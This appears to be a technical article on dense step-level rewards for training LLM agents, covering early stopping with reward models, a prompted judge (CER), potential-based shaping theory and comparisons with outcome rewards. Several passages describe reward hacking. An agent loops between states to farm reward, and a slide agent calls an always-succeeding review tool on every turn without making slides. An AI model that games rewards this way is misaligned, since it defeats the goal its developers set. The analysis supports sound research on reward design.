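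Another version of the model, trained on prefixes of random length, scores unfinished episodes. It stops an episode as a success when p, the estimated probability of success, rises above a threshold θ, and as a failure when p falls below 1 − θ. With θ = 0.9, it stopped 45% of τ²-Bench episodes and judged 84% of those correctly, which saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37%, judged 90% of those correctly and saved 16% of steps. With θ = 0.8, the savings roughly doubled, but accuracy fell to 74% on τ²-Bench and 77% on BFCLv3. A calibrated model would be right at least 80% of the time at that threshold, so the scores are overconfident. One possible reason is that the formula ignores how common success is on the task.

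### Training on predicted outcomes

Gill and colleagues then used Precog-RM to shorten the training of Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench. Each run had 50 batches of 20 tasks, with 16 attempts per task, for a total of 16,000 episodes. Episodes stopped early received a reward of 1 or 0 based on Precog-RM's prediction, and the rest of the group-relative method stayed the same.

In the "rolling" setup, the labelled attempts were finished episodes from the current run, so the model couldn't score a task until the agent had both succeeded and failed at it. In the "permanent" setup, the developer also supplied 16 attempts per task by a larger model before training began. The test success rates below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

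| Labelled attempts | θ | Always finished, of 16 | Compute saved | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | 16 | – | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| Rolling | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| Rolling | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% ± 2.8 |
| Rolling | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% ± 6.1 |
| Rolling | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% ± 3.0 |
| Permanent | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
| Permanent | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

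The main result is the 47.3% saving with a success rate within one standard deviation of ordinary training, though the average was 3.1 points lower. The untrained agent succeeded 20.8% of the time, so this setup kept 78% of the improvement from training. Three runs are too few to tell whether early stopping did no harm or eliminated half of the improvement.

The 47.3% also excludes the episodes needed beforehand. Training the τ²-Bench version of Precog-RM used about 11,000 labelled episodes, and the 16 permanent attempts for each of the 74 training tasks add 1,184 more. If all episodes are weighted equally, the reward model would save as many episodes as it required only during the second training run that uses it.

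In some setups, the first four attempts in each group always ran to the end, so at least a quarter of the group's rewards were real. These attempts also supply new labelled examples for the reference points. Without them, the only episodes that finish are those with uncertain predictions, which are poor examples of typical success and failure. A developer could also score the four attempts without stopping them to measure how often the predictions are wrong. In the two rolling setups with θ = 0.7, finishing four attempts made little difference to average success. Results varied less between runs, but that could be chance because each setup had only three runs.

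### When a stopped episode would have recovered

A wrong prediction in training can teach the agent to avoid a good strategy. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the date repair. Four go directly to the function that reads dates, and one of these succeeds. The other four first make the wrong edit, learn from the new error message and then undo the edit, and two of these succeed.

With real rewards, the group average is 3/8, or 0.375. The direct attempts average 0.25 and the detours 0.50, so their average advantages are −0.125 and +0.125, and training favours the detour. Now suppose the reward model predicts failure for all four detours because of the wrong edit, and stops them with a reward of 0. The group average falls to 1/8. The direct attempts now have an average advantage of +0.125 and the detours −0.125, so training favours the direct approach, even though it succeeds half as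 often.

Subtracting the group average can't correct this, because the error affects only half the group. Finishing a quarter of the attempts regardless of their scores helps only a little. If one direct attempt and one detour always run to the end, the detours' expected reward is 0.125 and their average advantage is still about −0.06. More than half of the detours would have to finish before training favoured them again. Half of the finished detours would succeed after the model had predicted failure, which would at least reveal the problem.

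The errors in the τ²-Bench experiments were probably smaller than in this example. When Gill and colleagues replayed finished training runs with θ = 0.8, the predicted rewards lowered the group average by 0.04, compared with 0.25 here. But errors on one type of attempt can be larger than the change in the average, and the mean absolute error in the replay was 0.16 to 0.18.

Rounding the score would introduce some error even if the model were perfectly calibrated, because an episode with a 19% chance of success would get a reward of 0. Using the score itself as the reward would avoid this error if the score is calibrated.

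*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) doesn't use predicted rewards. It pauses eight attempts at an ALFWorld task after ten steps and compares the actions so far. If the attempts are nearly identical, it drops the whole group from training, since all eight will probably get the same reward and contribute nothing to the update. In a test on 100 groups, this rule dropped 21, of which 17 would have ended with equal rewards. Training finished 10.7% faster, and success on 50 unseen tasks was 2.5 points higher, or about one task. The saving is much smaller than with Precog-RM, but wrongly dropping a group only loses information and doesn't reward the wrong behaviour.

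### Contextual Early Reward uses a prompted judge

Yao and colleagues also replace the rest of an episode with a score, but their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), trains no reward model. A prompted language model grades each prefix from 1 to 5 on several criteria written for the task, and the score is the weighted average of these grades, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For example, under one criterion for a bug in the web framework Django, a check counts only if the agent ran it on the edited code, not on a toy example or another installed version.

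For selection, CER works like the beam search described earlier, except that each round lasts 20 agent steps. The agent samples eight continuations, and the judge writes criteria after seeing them side by side. The judge also receives lessons from past tasks where its ranking disagreed with the tests. The search drops continuations that score below the prefix they started from and extends the best of the others. After the last round, the agent finishes only the highest-scoring prefix.

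On SWE-bench Verified, CER with a limit of 60 steps solved 67.6% of issues with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 71.4% with Qwen 3.6 27B. The best alternative, a judge that compared eight finished attempts, reached 63.4% and 69.4%. SWE-RM did worse than that judge with both models. With Nemotron, a single 20-step round of CER solved 64.8% and used 3.96 million tokens per issue, compared with 25.95 million for the judge.

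These results don't prove that CER's judge scores unfinished attempts better than the alternatives score finished ones. CER also improves the pool of attempts by extending the promising ones, whereas the alternatives choose among eight independent attempts. Many attempts had also already ended when CER scored them. At 60 steps, all candidates were still unfinished for only 188 of the 500 issues with Nemotron and 17 with Qwen. On those 188 Nemotron issues, CER solved 50.5% and the best alternative 48.4%, a difference of four issues. At 20 steps, all candidates were unfinished for 386 issues with Qwen, and CER solved slightly fewer of them than the best alternative, 63.7% compared with 64.8%.

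GPT-5.6 Sol compares finished attempts at each training task with their test results and writes criteria that distinguish good attempts from bad ones. A search then weights the criteria to fit the test results. During training, the agent, Qwen 3.5 9B, makes eight attempts at a task, each stopped at step 40. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, grades these partial attempts, and each one's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If the partial attempts are too similar, the method discards the group and samples another.

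Yao and colleagues compared CER with two baselines based on *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training terminal agents using only final results. Both baselines run every attempt to the end and use the test results, but TMax trains on the whole attempt, while TMax-40 trains only on the first 40 steps. The agent solved 44.5% of test issues before training, 49.7% after TMax, 49.8% after TMax-40 and 51.6% after CER. At the same point in training, CER had used 52.7% fewer tokens than TMax, including those used by the judge. TMax-40 did as well as TMax, so training on only the first 40 steps seems to lose nothing, but it doesn't explain CER's lead.

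### Why did training work with 60.9% agreement?

The result is puzzling because the judge agreed with the tests on only 60.9% of the 21,938 pairs of attempts whose test results differed.

However, even a perfect forecast would often disagree with the test results. Suppose two prefixes have true success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The chance that only the better one succeeds is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that only the worse one does is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When exactly one succeeds, it is the better one 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the time. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the figure is 60%. An agreement of 60.9% could therefore mean that the judge is poor, or that it is good and the attempts were about equally promising at step 40.

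Yao and colleagues similarly suggest that some disagreements may be mistakes by the judge, while others may come from useful behaviour that the tests don't measure or from events after step 40. They don't measure how much each contributes. They also argue that a reward based only on the prefix can be less noisy, because luck later in the episode doesn't affect it.

The 60.9% also excludes pairs with the same test result, from which CER gets much of its training signal. In 43.8% of the sampled groups, all eight attempts would have succeeded or all would have failed. A pass-or-fail reward provides no training signal in these groups, but CER rated the attempts differently in most of them, and they made up 40.5% of the groups used for training. Nobody has shown directly that the attempts CER rated higher in these groups were better.

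Finally, averaging over many groups reduces random errors. Yao and colleagues show that these errors shrink by the square root of the number of groups, which is a factor of four for the 16 groups in each of their updates.

A simpler explanation for CER's lead may be that its criteria contain some of GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge about how to repair code. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than the agent, and the baselines had only the test results. Yao and colleagues could check this by having the 9-billion-parameter model write the criteria. In preliminary experiments, they found that when a relatively weak model wrote the criteria during training, the results were worse than from training on the tests.

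CER's 1.9-point lead is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues split SWE-bench Verified in three ways and trained on only 250 issues each time, while the original TMax recipe used 14,600 tasks. Their TMax runs soon stopped improving, so CER's lead might shrink or disappear with more tasks. The 95% confidence intervals, about one point either way, come from repeated attempts at the test issues and omit the variation between training runs, so another run of either method could easily change the lead.

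The 52.7% saving doesn't account for preparing the criteria either. Someone first has to run attempts at every training task to the end, test them, and pay for GPT-5.6 Sol to compare them. The criteria can be reused in later training on the same tasks, but a new task needs new finished attempts. CER therefore removes the remaining steps and the tests from the training loop, but still needs them to prepare the criteria.

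The cutoff can't be much earlier than step 40 either. On one of the three splits, the trained agents solved 48.1% of test issues with a limit of 10 steps, 48.3% with 20, 49.8% with 30 and 52.7% with 40. In a sample of 500 episodes, the median agent made its first edit at step 22 and first checked an edit at step 28, so the first 20 steps often contain little more than reading.

CER's scores are comparable only between prefixes of the same length. When Yao and colleagues had the judge score 500 episodes every ten steps without comparing attempts, the average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, even though the episodes and their outcomes were the same. The cross-entropy was 0.755 at step 10, already worse than the 0.693 from giving every episode a score of 0.5, and it reached 3.514 by step 100. Rewarding an agent for each increase in this score would therefore mostly reward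 it for taking more steps.

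## How can a score be turned into a dense reward without changing the goal?

The simplest way to turn a score into a dense reward is to give the agent its score as a reward at every step. But this rewards the agent for staying in a promising position, whether or not it ever finishes the task.

Suppose the repair agent can move between two positions by making an edit and undoing it, and the reward model scores one position 0.6 and the other 0.4. Each round trip earns 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, as much as a working patch if the reward for success is 1. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent can earn 50 by going back and forth. An agent that fixes the bug in 20 steps with an average score of 0.7 earns only 15, 14 from the scores and 1 from the patch. More accurate scores wouldn't solve this, because 0.6 and 0.4 may already be the correct chances of success.

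Subtracting a constant doesn't solve the problem either. If the developer deducts 0.5 from every score, the round trip earns nothing, but the agent loses 0.3 per step on a hard task with a score of 0.2. It can then get more reward by submitting an empty patch immediately than by working on the bug.

A better option is to reward changes in the score. An agent that moves from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.2 and loses 0.2 if it moves back, so the round trip earns nothing. The deduction is essential because an agent rewarded for rises but not penalised for falls could earn 0.2 on every round trip. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment with the same flaw, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting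 point.

### The shaping theorem

Paying for changes is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Let Φ (the potential) be any function that assigns a number to each state s. For an agent, the state can be the prefix, and Φ can be the reward model's score for it. When an action a takes the agent from s to s′, the developer adds

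F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor that the task already uses for later rewards. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds however inaccurate Φ is.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment if the developer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the developer has certain kinds of partial knowledge.

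To see why the theorem works, add up the shaping rewards over three steps, discounting the later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. For an episode of N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can influence Φ(s_N), the potential of the state where the episode ends, but not Φ(s₀), because every attempt at the task starts from the same state.

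### The last potential has to be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how the last term can change the goal. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the state with no original reward whenever γ is above about 0.10.

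Potentials between 0 and 1 can cause the same problem. Suppose one way of repairing bugs works 60% of the time and its patches average a score of 0.5. Another works 50% of the time, but its neater patches average 0.9. Without discounting, and leaving out Φ(s₀), the first earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the second earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then takes back whatever the agent has gained from a high score. Here is a short repair with γ = 1:

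| Step | Score before | Score after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browse files | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Try an edit | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Correct the edit | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Submit the patch | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

The shaping rewards add up to −0.30, the negative of the starting score. If the patch works, the last step receives a reward of 1 − 0.90 = +0.10, and the whole episode totals 0.70. If the patch fails, the last step receives a reward of −0.90, and the episode totals −0.30. A successful episode always totals exactly 1 more than a failed one, however high the failed patch scored before the last step.

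Leaving out the last shaping reward, as Grześ himself had proposed in earlier work, only moves the problem back one step, to the score just before the end. Episodes that hit a step limit also need a final potential of zero, because the state where they stop depends on the agent's earlier actions.

Setting the final potential to zero also protects against scores that rise with the length of an episode, like the CER scores that went from 0.43 to 0.85 between steps 10 and 100. The agent gains 0.42 along the way and loses it at the end. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only success earns a reward, the zero gives every failed episode the same shaped return, including one that nearly solved the task. Its method keeps non-zero final potentials and gives up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

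### Other ways to lose the guarantee

The discount factor γ in the shaping formula has to match the γ in training. Suppose the developer rewards the plain change in score, which sets γ to 1 in the formula, but training multiplies later rewards by 0.99 per step. A round trip from 0.4 to 0.6 and back then gives a net reward of 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002, and the agent can repeat the trip to collect more. If γ is 1 in training, as is common for language models, Klassen's version of the theorem also requires every episode to end eventually.

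The score for a prefix has to have the same value both times it enters the sum, first when the agent arrives at the prefix and then when it leaves. If a prompted judge's score for the same prefix varies between calls, the developer should save the first score and reuse it.

Normalising the rewards can also break the cancellation. If the average shaping reward is −0.01 per step, subtracting that average adds 0.01 to every step, so a 100-step episode earns 0.60 more than a 40-step episode with the same result. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation among the areas where theory and practice often diverge.

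The potential can depend on more than the current state of the environment. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the approach to potentials that depend on any set of variables, again with a correction at the end of the episode. A reward model that reads the full history of an episode can therefore supply the potential.

### Why safe shaping may change nothing

Plain group-relative training gives each episode one total reward. Correct shaping changes that total by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all eight attempts at a task, so subtracting the group's average removes the change. Scoring all 320 steps in the group therefore produces the same update as using no reward model.

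Shaping makes a difference only if training credits each step separately. The usual way is to credit a step with all the rewards from that point on. With γ = 1 and an outcome reward R at the end, the credit for the action at prefix h is

R − Φ(h)

This is the outcome minus a baseline, which depends on the prefix but not on the action. A baseline doesn't change the average update. It pushes the probabilities of all possible actions at h in the same direction, and these pushes cancel because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

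At step 14 of the repair, V(h) was 0.20, the trial edit led to success half the time, and browsing led to success 10% of the time. With Φ(h) = 0.20, a success gets a credit of 0.80 and a failure gets −0.20. The average credit is 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.30 for the edit and 0.1 × 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.20 = −0.10 for browsing, which are exactly the two actions' advantages. If the reward model wrongly scores the prefix 0.60, the average credits become −0.10 and −0.50. The gap between them remains 0.40, so the average update is the same.

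Accurate scores make the update less noisy. Suppose the agent has fixed the bug by step 35 and is only tidying up, with a 0.95 chance of success. If the patch passes, plain group-relative training with two successes in eight attempts gives each of these last steps +0.75. Using the score as a baseline gives each of them +0.05, which better reflects how little they contributed.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved a similar result for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experience, both change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if these depend only on differences between the estimates, because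 Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that the learner corrects with experience.

Even a perfect potential therefore doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25×25 grid world and found that learning speed still depended heavily on the learner's initial estimates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, since the two learners have to see the same sequence of samples.

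*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) derives the baseline result directly for language models. It takes a model trained to imitate expert answers and uses the log-probability the model gives each token as a dense reward. It shows that this reward equals an underlying reward plus the change in value from one token to the next, so the value enters the policy update only as a baseline. However, the underlying reward explains the experts' behaviour and needn't agree with a test suite, so the theorem doesn't show that it is safe to add these log-probabilities to a test result.

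### Faster credit depends on accurate scores

The developer can use the scores as more than a baseline by crediting each step mainly with its own change in score. The trial edit then gets +0.30 immediately, and chance in the remaining 26 steps doesn't affect its credit. Generalised advantage estimation, which Xi and colleagues used to build their training targets, allows either approach. It adds later changes in score to the step's own change, multiplying each later one by a further factor of λ. The sum is R − Φ(h) when λ = 1, which uses the score only as a baseline, and the step's own change when λ = 0.

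But below λ = 1, errors in the score affect the average update. Suppose an agent with a 0.50 chance of success writes a confident progress note. The note doesn't change that chance, but the score rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and falls back 20 steps later. With λ = 1, the average credit for the note is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. With λ = 0, it is +0.10. With λ = 0.95, the later fall counts for only 36%, so the note still earns about +0.06, and training will produce more such notes. The shaping theorem holds for any Φ only because later changes in the score count in full.

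So a dense reward that speeds up learning more than a baseline would usually depends on the scores being accurate. This may be a reasonable trade if the scores are good, but the developer can't cite the theorem as proof that the goal is unchanged.

### Scores for actions and changing scores

Many reward models score an action before it runs, so their output is closer to Q(h,a) than to V(h). The formula for such a potential, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it, is

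F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

From any step onward, these rewards add up to −Φ(s,a), which now depends on the action. Using them naively with perfect scores removes the entire learning signal. The edit at step 14 leads to success 50% of the time and has a score of 0.50, while browsing leads to success 10% of the time and has a score of 0.10, so both receive an average credit of zero.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, who proposed action-dependent potentials in 2003, corrected for this by having the learner add Φ(s,a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action. A language model that samples actions from its own probabilities has no such step. The developer could instead score several possible actions and average the scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average is a proper state potential, and at step 14 it is V(h) = 0.20. Scoring the prefix again after each action's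 output arrives is even simpler.

Updating the reward model during training creates a different problem. Suppose the agent reaches a prefix that the old model scores 0.4, and an update raises the score to 0.7 before the agent leaves. If the agent receives 0.4 on arrival and has 0.7 deducted when it leaves, it loses 0.3 only because the model changed. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko showed that the guarantee can still hold with a changing potential if the amount deducted when the agent leaves equals the amount it received on arrival. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. The easiest way to make these amounts match is to score each episode with a single version of the reward model.

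The guarantee covers which policies are optimal, but training may still fail to find them. Bahrpeyma notes that there is little theory on how a changing potential interacts with neural networks, stored episodes, and value estimates trained on their own predictions.

### A recipe that adds one cent per action

In March 2026, Kumar and Arunachalam, in *Learning to Present*, published a recipe for training an agent to make slide presentations. The agent has 14 tools, for tasks such as searching the web, creating slides and reviewing the deck, and can take up to 35 turns. After each turn, the environment computes a quality score Q between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average of six measures, including whether the slides render properly, how good they look to a language model, and how well another prompt can reconstruct the original assignment from them. (Q here means quality, not the value of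 an action.) The reward for a step is

r = (Q_new − Q_old) + r_action

where r_action is +0.01 for a successful action, −0.02 for a failed one, and +0.1 for successfully finishing the presentation. Kumar and Arunachalam describe this as potential-based shaping and conclude that it preserves the optimal policy.

The first part of the formula does have the right structure, because the quality changes add up to the quality of the last deck minus that of the first, and an empty deck has a quality of zero. An agent that makes a slide, deletes it and makes it again therefore gains nothing from the repetition. Caching the language model's grades also helps, because identical slides then get the same score.

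Strictly speaking, this part isn't shaping, because the finished deck gets no separate reward. The quality changes are the goal itself, rewarded step by step. If Kumar and Arunachalam followed the theorem and set the final potential to zero, the changes would cancel out and they would have to reward the final quality separately.

The theorem doesn't cover r_action, because +0.01 for every successful action isn't a difference between two potentials. Ten needless actions earn 0.1, as much as the bonus for finishing. Suppose two agents make the same deck and all their actions succeed. One finishes on turn 22 and earns 21 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.31 in action rewards. The other never finishes and calls a harmless tool until the 35-turn limit, earning 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. Finishing before turn 26 therefore earns less than never finishing. An agent earns the most by taking 34 other actions first and finishing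 on turn 35.

After 1,000 training steps, the agent called the deck-review tool on all 35 turns, made no slides, and earned a reward of 0.35. The tool always reports success, whatever the deck's state. The 0.01 bonus can't fully explain this behavior, because an agent that makes a deck of quality 0.72 and finishes on turn 22 earns about 1.03 by the same formula. The training code also imposed penalties of 1 for a failed tool call and 2 for an unreadable one, which made the review tool a safe choice for an agent that often failed with the other tools. Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the lack of a KL penalty and their use of groups of only two attempts.

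They suggest penalizing the use of tools that only report information, or reducing the bonus with repeated use. A simpler change would be to drop the +0.01. If the developer wants shorter episodes, a small penalty per action is reasonable, but the penalty should count as part of the goal.

### Progress under a separate policy

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues credit an action with the outcome reward and, in addition, with the progress it makes for a different policy. They call this second policy the prover and write it as μ. The total credit is

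Q^π(h,a) + αA^μ(h,a)

where π is the agent's policy and α sets the weight of the progress term. The agent's own advantage would be useless here. A^π differs from Q^π only by a baseline, so adding it would make the average update larger by a factor of 1 + α without changing its direction.

A prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because if it always fails or can succeed from anywhere, its success rate won't distinguish a good step from a bad one. Setlur and colleagues recommend provers that pick the best of several attempts by the agent. The following table uses invented figures to compare two possible actions by the agent's own chance of success afterwards and by the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

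| Agent's chance after each action | Difference | Best-of-4 chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 and 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 and 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.05 | above 0.999 for both | below 0.001 |

The prover makes the difference almost four times as large when the agent rarely succeeds, which is when outcome rewards provide the least information. The difference disappears when the agent nearly always succeeds.

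In a written mathematical solution, A^μ is the change a step makes in the prover's chance of success, so it is a difference between two potentials. If each step were credited with all future changes, those changes would again reduce to a baseline. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change, so the prover can influence what the agent learns, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the goal stays the same.

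Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time after opening a debugger and 50% of the time after printing the date field. A prover that understands the debugger succeeds 90% of the time after opening it and 60% of the time after printing the field. The outcome term is then 0.30 higher for printing, and the progress term is 0.30α higher for the debugger. With α above 1, training pushes the agent towards the debugger, even though the agent succeeds less often with it. Setlur and colleagues account for this risk in their analysis, because the improvement they guarantee depends both on how strongly the prover distinguishes between actions and on how well its advantages agree with the agent's own. A best-of-four prover built from the agent itself would avoid this mistake, since it ranks single actions in the same order as the agent's own chances of success.

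### Crediting the lowest future score

PURE, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 for mathematical reasoning, keeps the raw step scores but credits each step with the lowest score from that point on instead of adding the scores up. The agent that alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.4 however often it repeats the loop. An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it.

Standard training code adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues transform the scores first. Each score r_i becomes

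r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

where the sum runs over all steps of the solution and T is a small temperature. The weights add up to 1, and almost all the weight goes to the lowest score. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and T = 0.1, the transformed rewards are about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. Adding up the rewards from each step on gives roughly 0.20 for the first step, 0.20 for the second and zero for the third. The worst step therefore determines the credit for itself and for everything before it, while later steps get almost none. Training then compares these figures with those of other attempts, so a solution whose worst step scores 0.2 does worse than one whose worst step scores 0.7.

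Using the minimum step score suits written mathematics better than it suits agents, which can undo their mistakes. If the reward model measures correctness and gives the trial edit at step 14 a zero, the first 14 steps of the repair get zero credit, even though the edit revealed the fault and the patch worked. The minimum also favours short episodes, since every additional step could lower it. PURE removes the incentive to repeat steps for extra reward, but no theorem connects maximising the minimum with success, and Cheng and colleagues still saw models exploit the score in training.

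### Paying step rewards only after success

Another way to protect the goal is to pay step rewards only if the episode succeeds. *AREX* (2026), a research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, uses this rule with bonuses for key steps. Rule-based detectors mark steps such as the first tool call that finds evidence for the answer, or the point where the agent rejects a wrong hypothesis and changes direction. The advantage of step j in episode i is

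A_ij = A_i + λB_ij

where A_i is the usual group-relative advantage of the episode. B_ij is the step's bonus, which is zero unless the episode's outcome reward is positive. (This λ is just the weight of the bonus.) Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also recommends making rewards conditional on correctness once an agent has learned to exploit a reward with several components.

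The condition limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose success pays 1 and the bonuses in a successful episode can add at most 0.1. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time without bonuses earns 0.90 on average. One that succeeds 85% of the time and always collects the full bonus earns 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935, so training can still favour the less successful policy. However, if p* is the highest possible success rate and b is the largest total bonus, the policy with the highest reward succeeds at least

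p* / (1 + b)

of the time. With b = 0.1, the success rate can be at most about 9% lower than the best, in relative terms. Without the condition, there is no such limit. On tasks where even the best policy succeeds only 5% of the time, a policy that always fails but collects a bonus of 0.1 would earn more than one that always goes straight for the solution.

The rule is also most limiting when success is rare. If the agent succeeds on 2% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time (0.98⁸). In those groups, no step earns a bonus and the outcomes provide no signal either.

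Even if one of the eight attempts succeeds, the good steps in the other seven still get the negative advantage of a failed episode. If all eight succeed, the outcomes cancel and the bonuses are the only signal left. The rule therefore adds the most information on tasks the agent can already solve, and none on the tasks where a dense reward would be most useful.

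## Do dense rewards train better agents than outcome rewards?

The case for dense rewards is strongest when an agent rarely succeeds. At a 5% success rate, all attempts in a group of eight fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and those groups provide no signal for plain group-relative training. At a 20% success rate, about 17% of groups provide no signal, and at 50% fewer than 1% do.

Instead of using a step-level reward model, a developer can enlarge the groups, although at a 5% success rate, groups need 45 attempts each to keep the share with no success below 10%. A developer can also use a graded final reward, such as the share of required changes that the agent made correctly, which scores a nearly correct attempt above one that got almost everything wrong. But this reward still gives every step of an episode the same credit.

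A dense reward can therefore help by distinguishing between episodes with the same outcome or between steps of the same episode. Only the second requires step-level scores, so a fair comparison has to separate the two effects.

### Gains with learned step rewards

Choudhury trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama agent on the reward model's scores alone. On 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld games, the agent's success rate was 64.9% before reinforcement learning and 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after the first, second and third rounds of training. The number of actions it needed per game fell from 14.9 to 12.7.

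This shows that an agent can learn from step scores, but not that step scores work better than outcome rewards. The main comparison includes prompted models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 76.1%, but no agent trained on outcomes alone. Such an agent might have done just as well, since it would have started with a 65% success rate, which is high enough that almost every group contains a success.

The experiments with iStar do include that baseline. Liu and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add the step reward to it as a second advantage:

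A_ij = A_i + αB_ij

A_i is the usual group-relative advantage of episode i. B_ij compares the reward for step j with the rewards for all steps in the group, and α is 1. The table shows success rates in percent for 7-billion-parameter agents, averaged over three training runs. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo some mistakes. The outcome-only method is RLOO, a close relative of GRPO.

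| Task | Before training | Outcome reward only | With iStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 21.5 | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.5 ± 2.8 |
| VisualSokoban | 14.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

On WebShop, iStar scored 6.4 points higher than GRPO, the best outcome-only method, which reached 80.1%. iStar also matched the RLOO agent's final score there in about half as many training steps. Liu and colleagues report that the second model adds little computation because running the episodes takes most of the time.

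One of their additional tests helps separate the benefit of better episode-level rewards from that of step-level credit. They merged the step rewards into each episode's final reward, which could then distinguish episodes but not steps. In single training runs on WebShop, the agent succeeded 76.6% of the time with outcome rewards alone, 81.3% with the merged reward and 89.1% with full iStar. On VisualSokoban, the figures were 85.9%, 88.3% and 93.0%. In both tasks, a little over a third of iStar's gain over outcome rewards alone remained without step-level credit.

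The improvement was much smaller in the simulated conversations of SOTOPIA, where GPT-4o grades how well the agent achieved its social goal. On a ten-point scale, the score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 (2%) when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 (7%) when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues claim gains of up to 14% and 48%, but those figures correspond to the differences of 0.14 and 0.48 points. The 0.14-point gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

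### TRACE measures progress with the known answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gets step rewards without training a reward model. It trains search agents on questions with short, known answers. After each tool call, it gives the episode so far to a frozen copy of the original agent and computes ℓ, the average log-probability that the copy assigns to the tokens of the correct answer. A search that finds useful evidence should raise ℓ by making the correct answer easier to predict.

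They turn this log-probability into a remaining gap, d = −ℓ + 0.1, and reward each tool call with

δ = ln(d_before / d_after)

Halving the gap earns 0.69, whether the agent is close to the answer or far from it. Here is an invented episode with three tool calls:

| Latest event | ℓ | Gap d | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the question | −3.9 | 4.0 | – |
| A search returns promising links | −1.9 | 2.0 | +0.69 |
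| The agent opens an irrelevant page | −2.0 | 2.1 | −0.05 |
| The agent opens the page with the answer | −0.4 | 0.5 | +1.44 |

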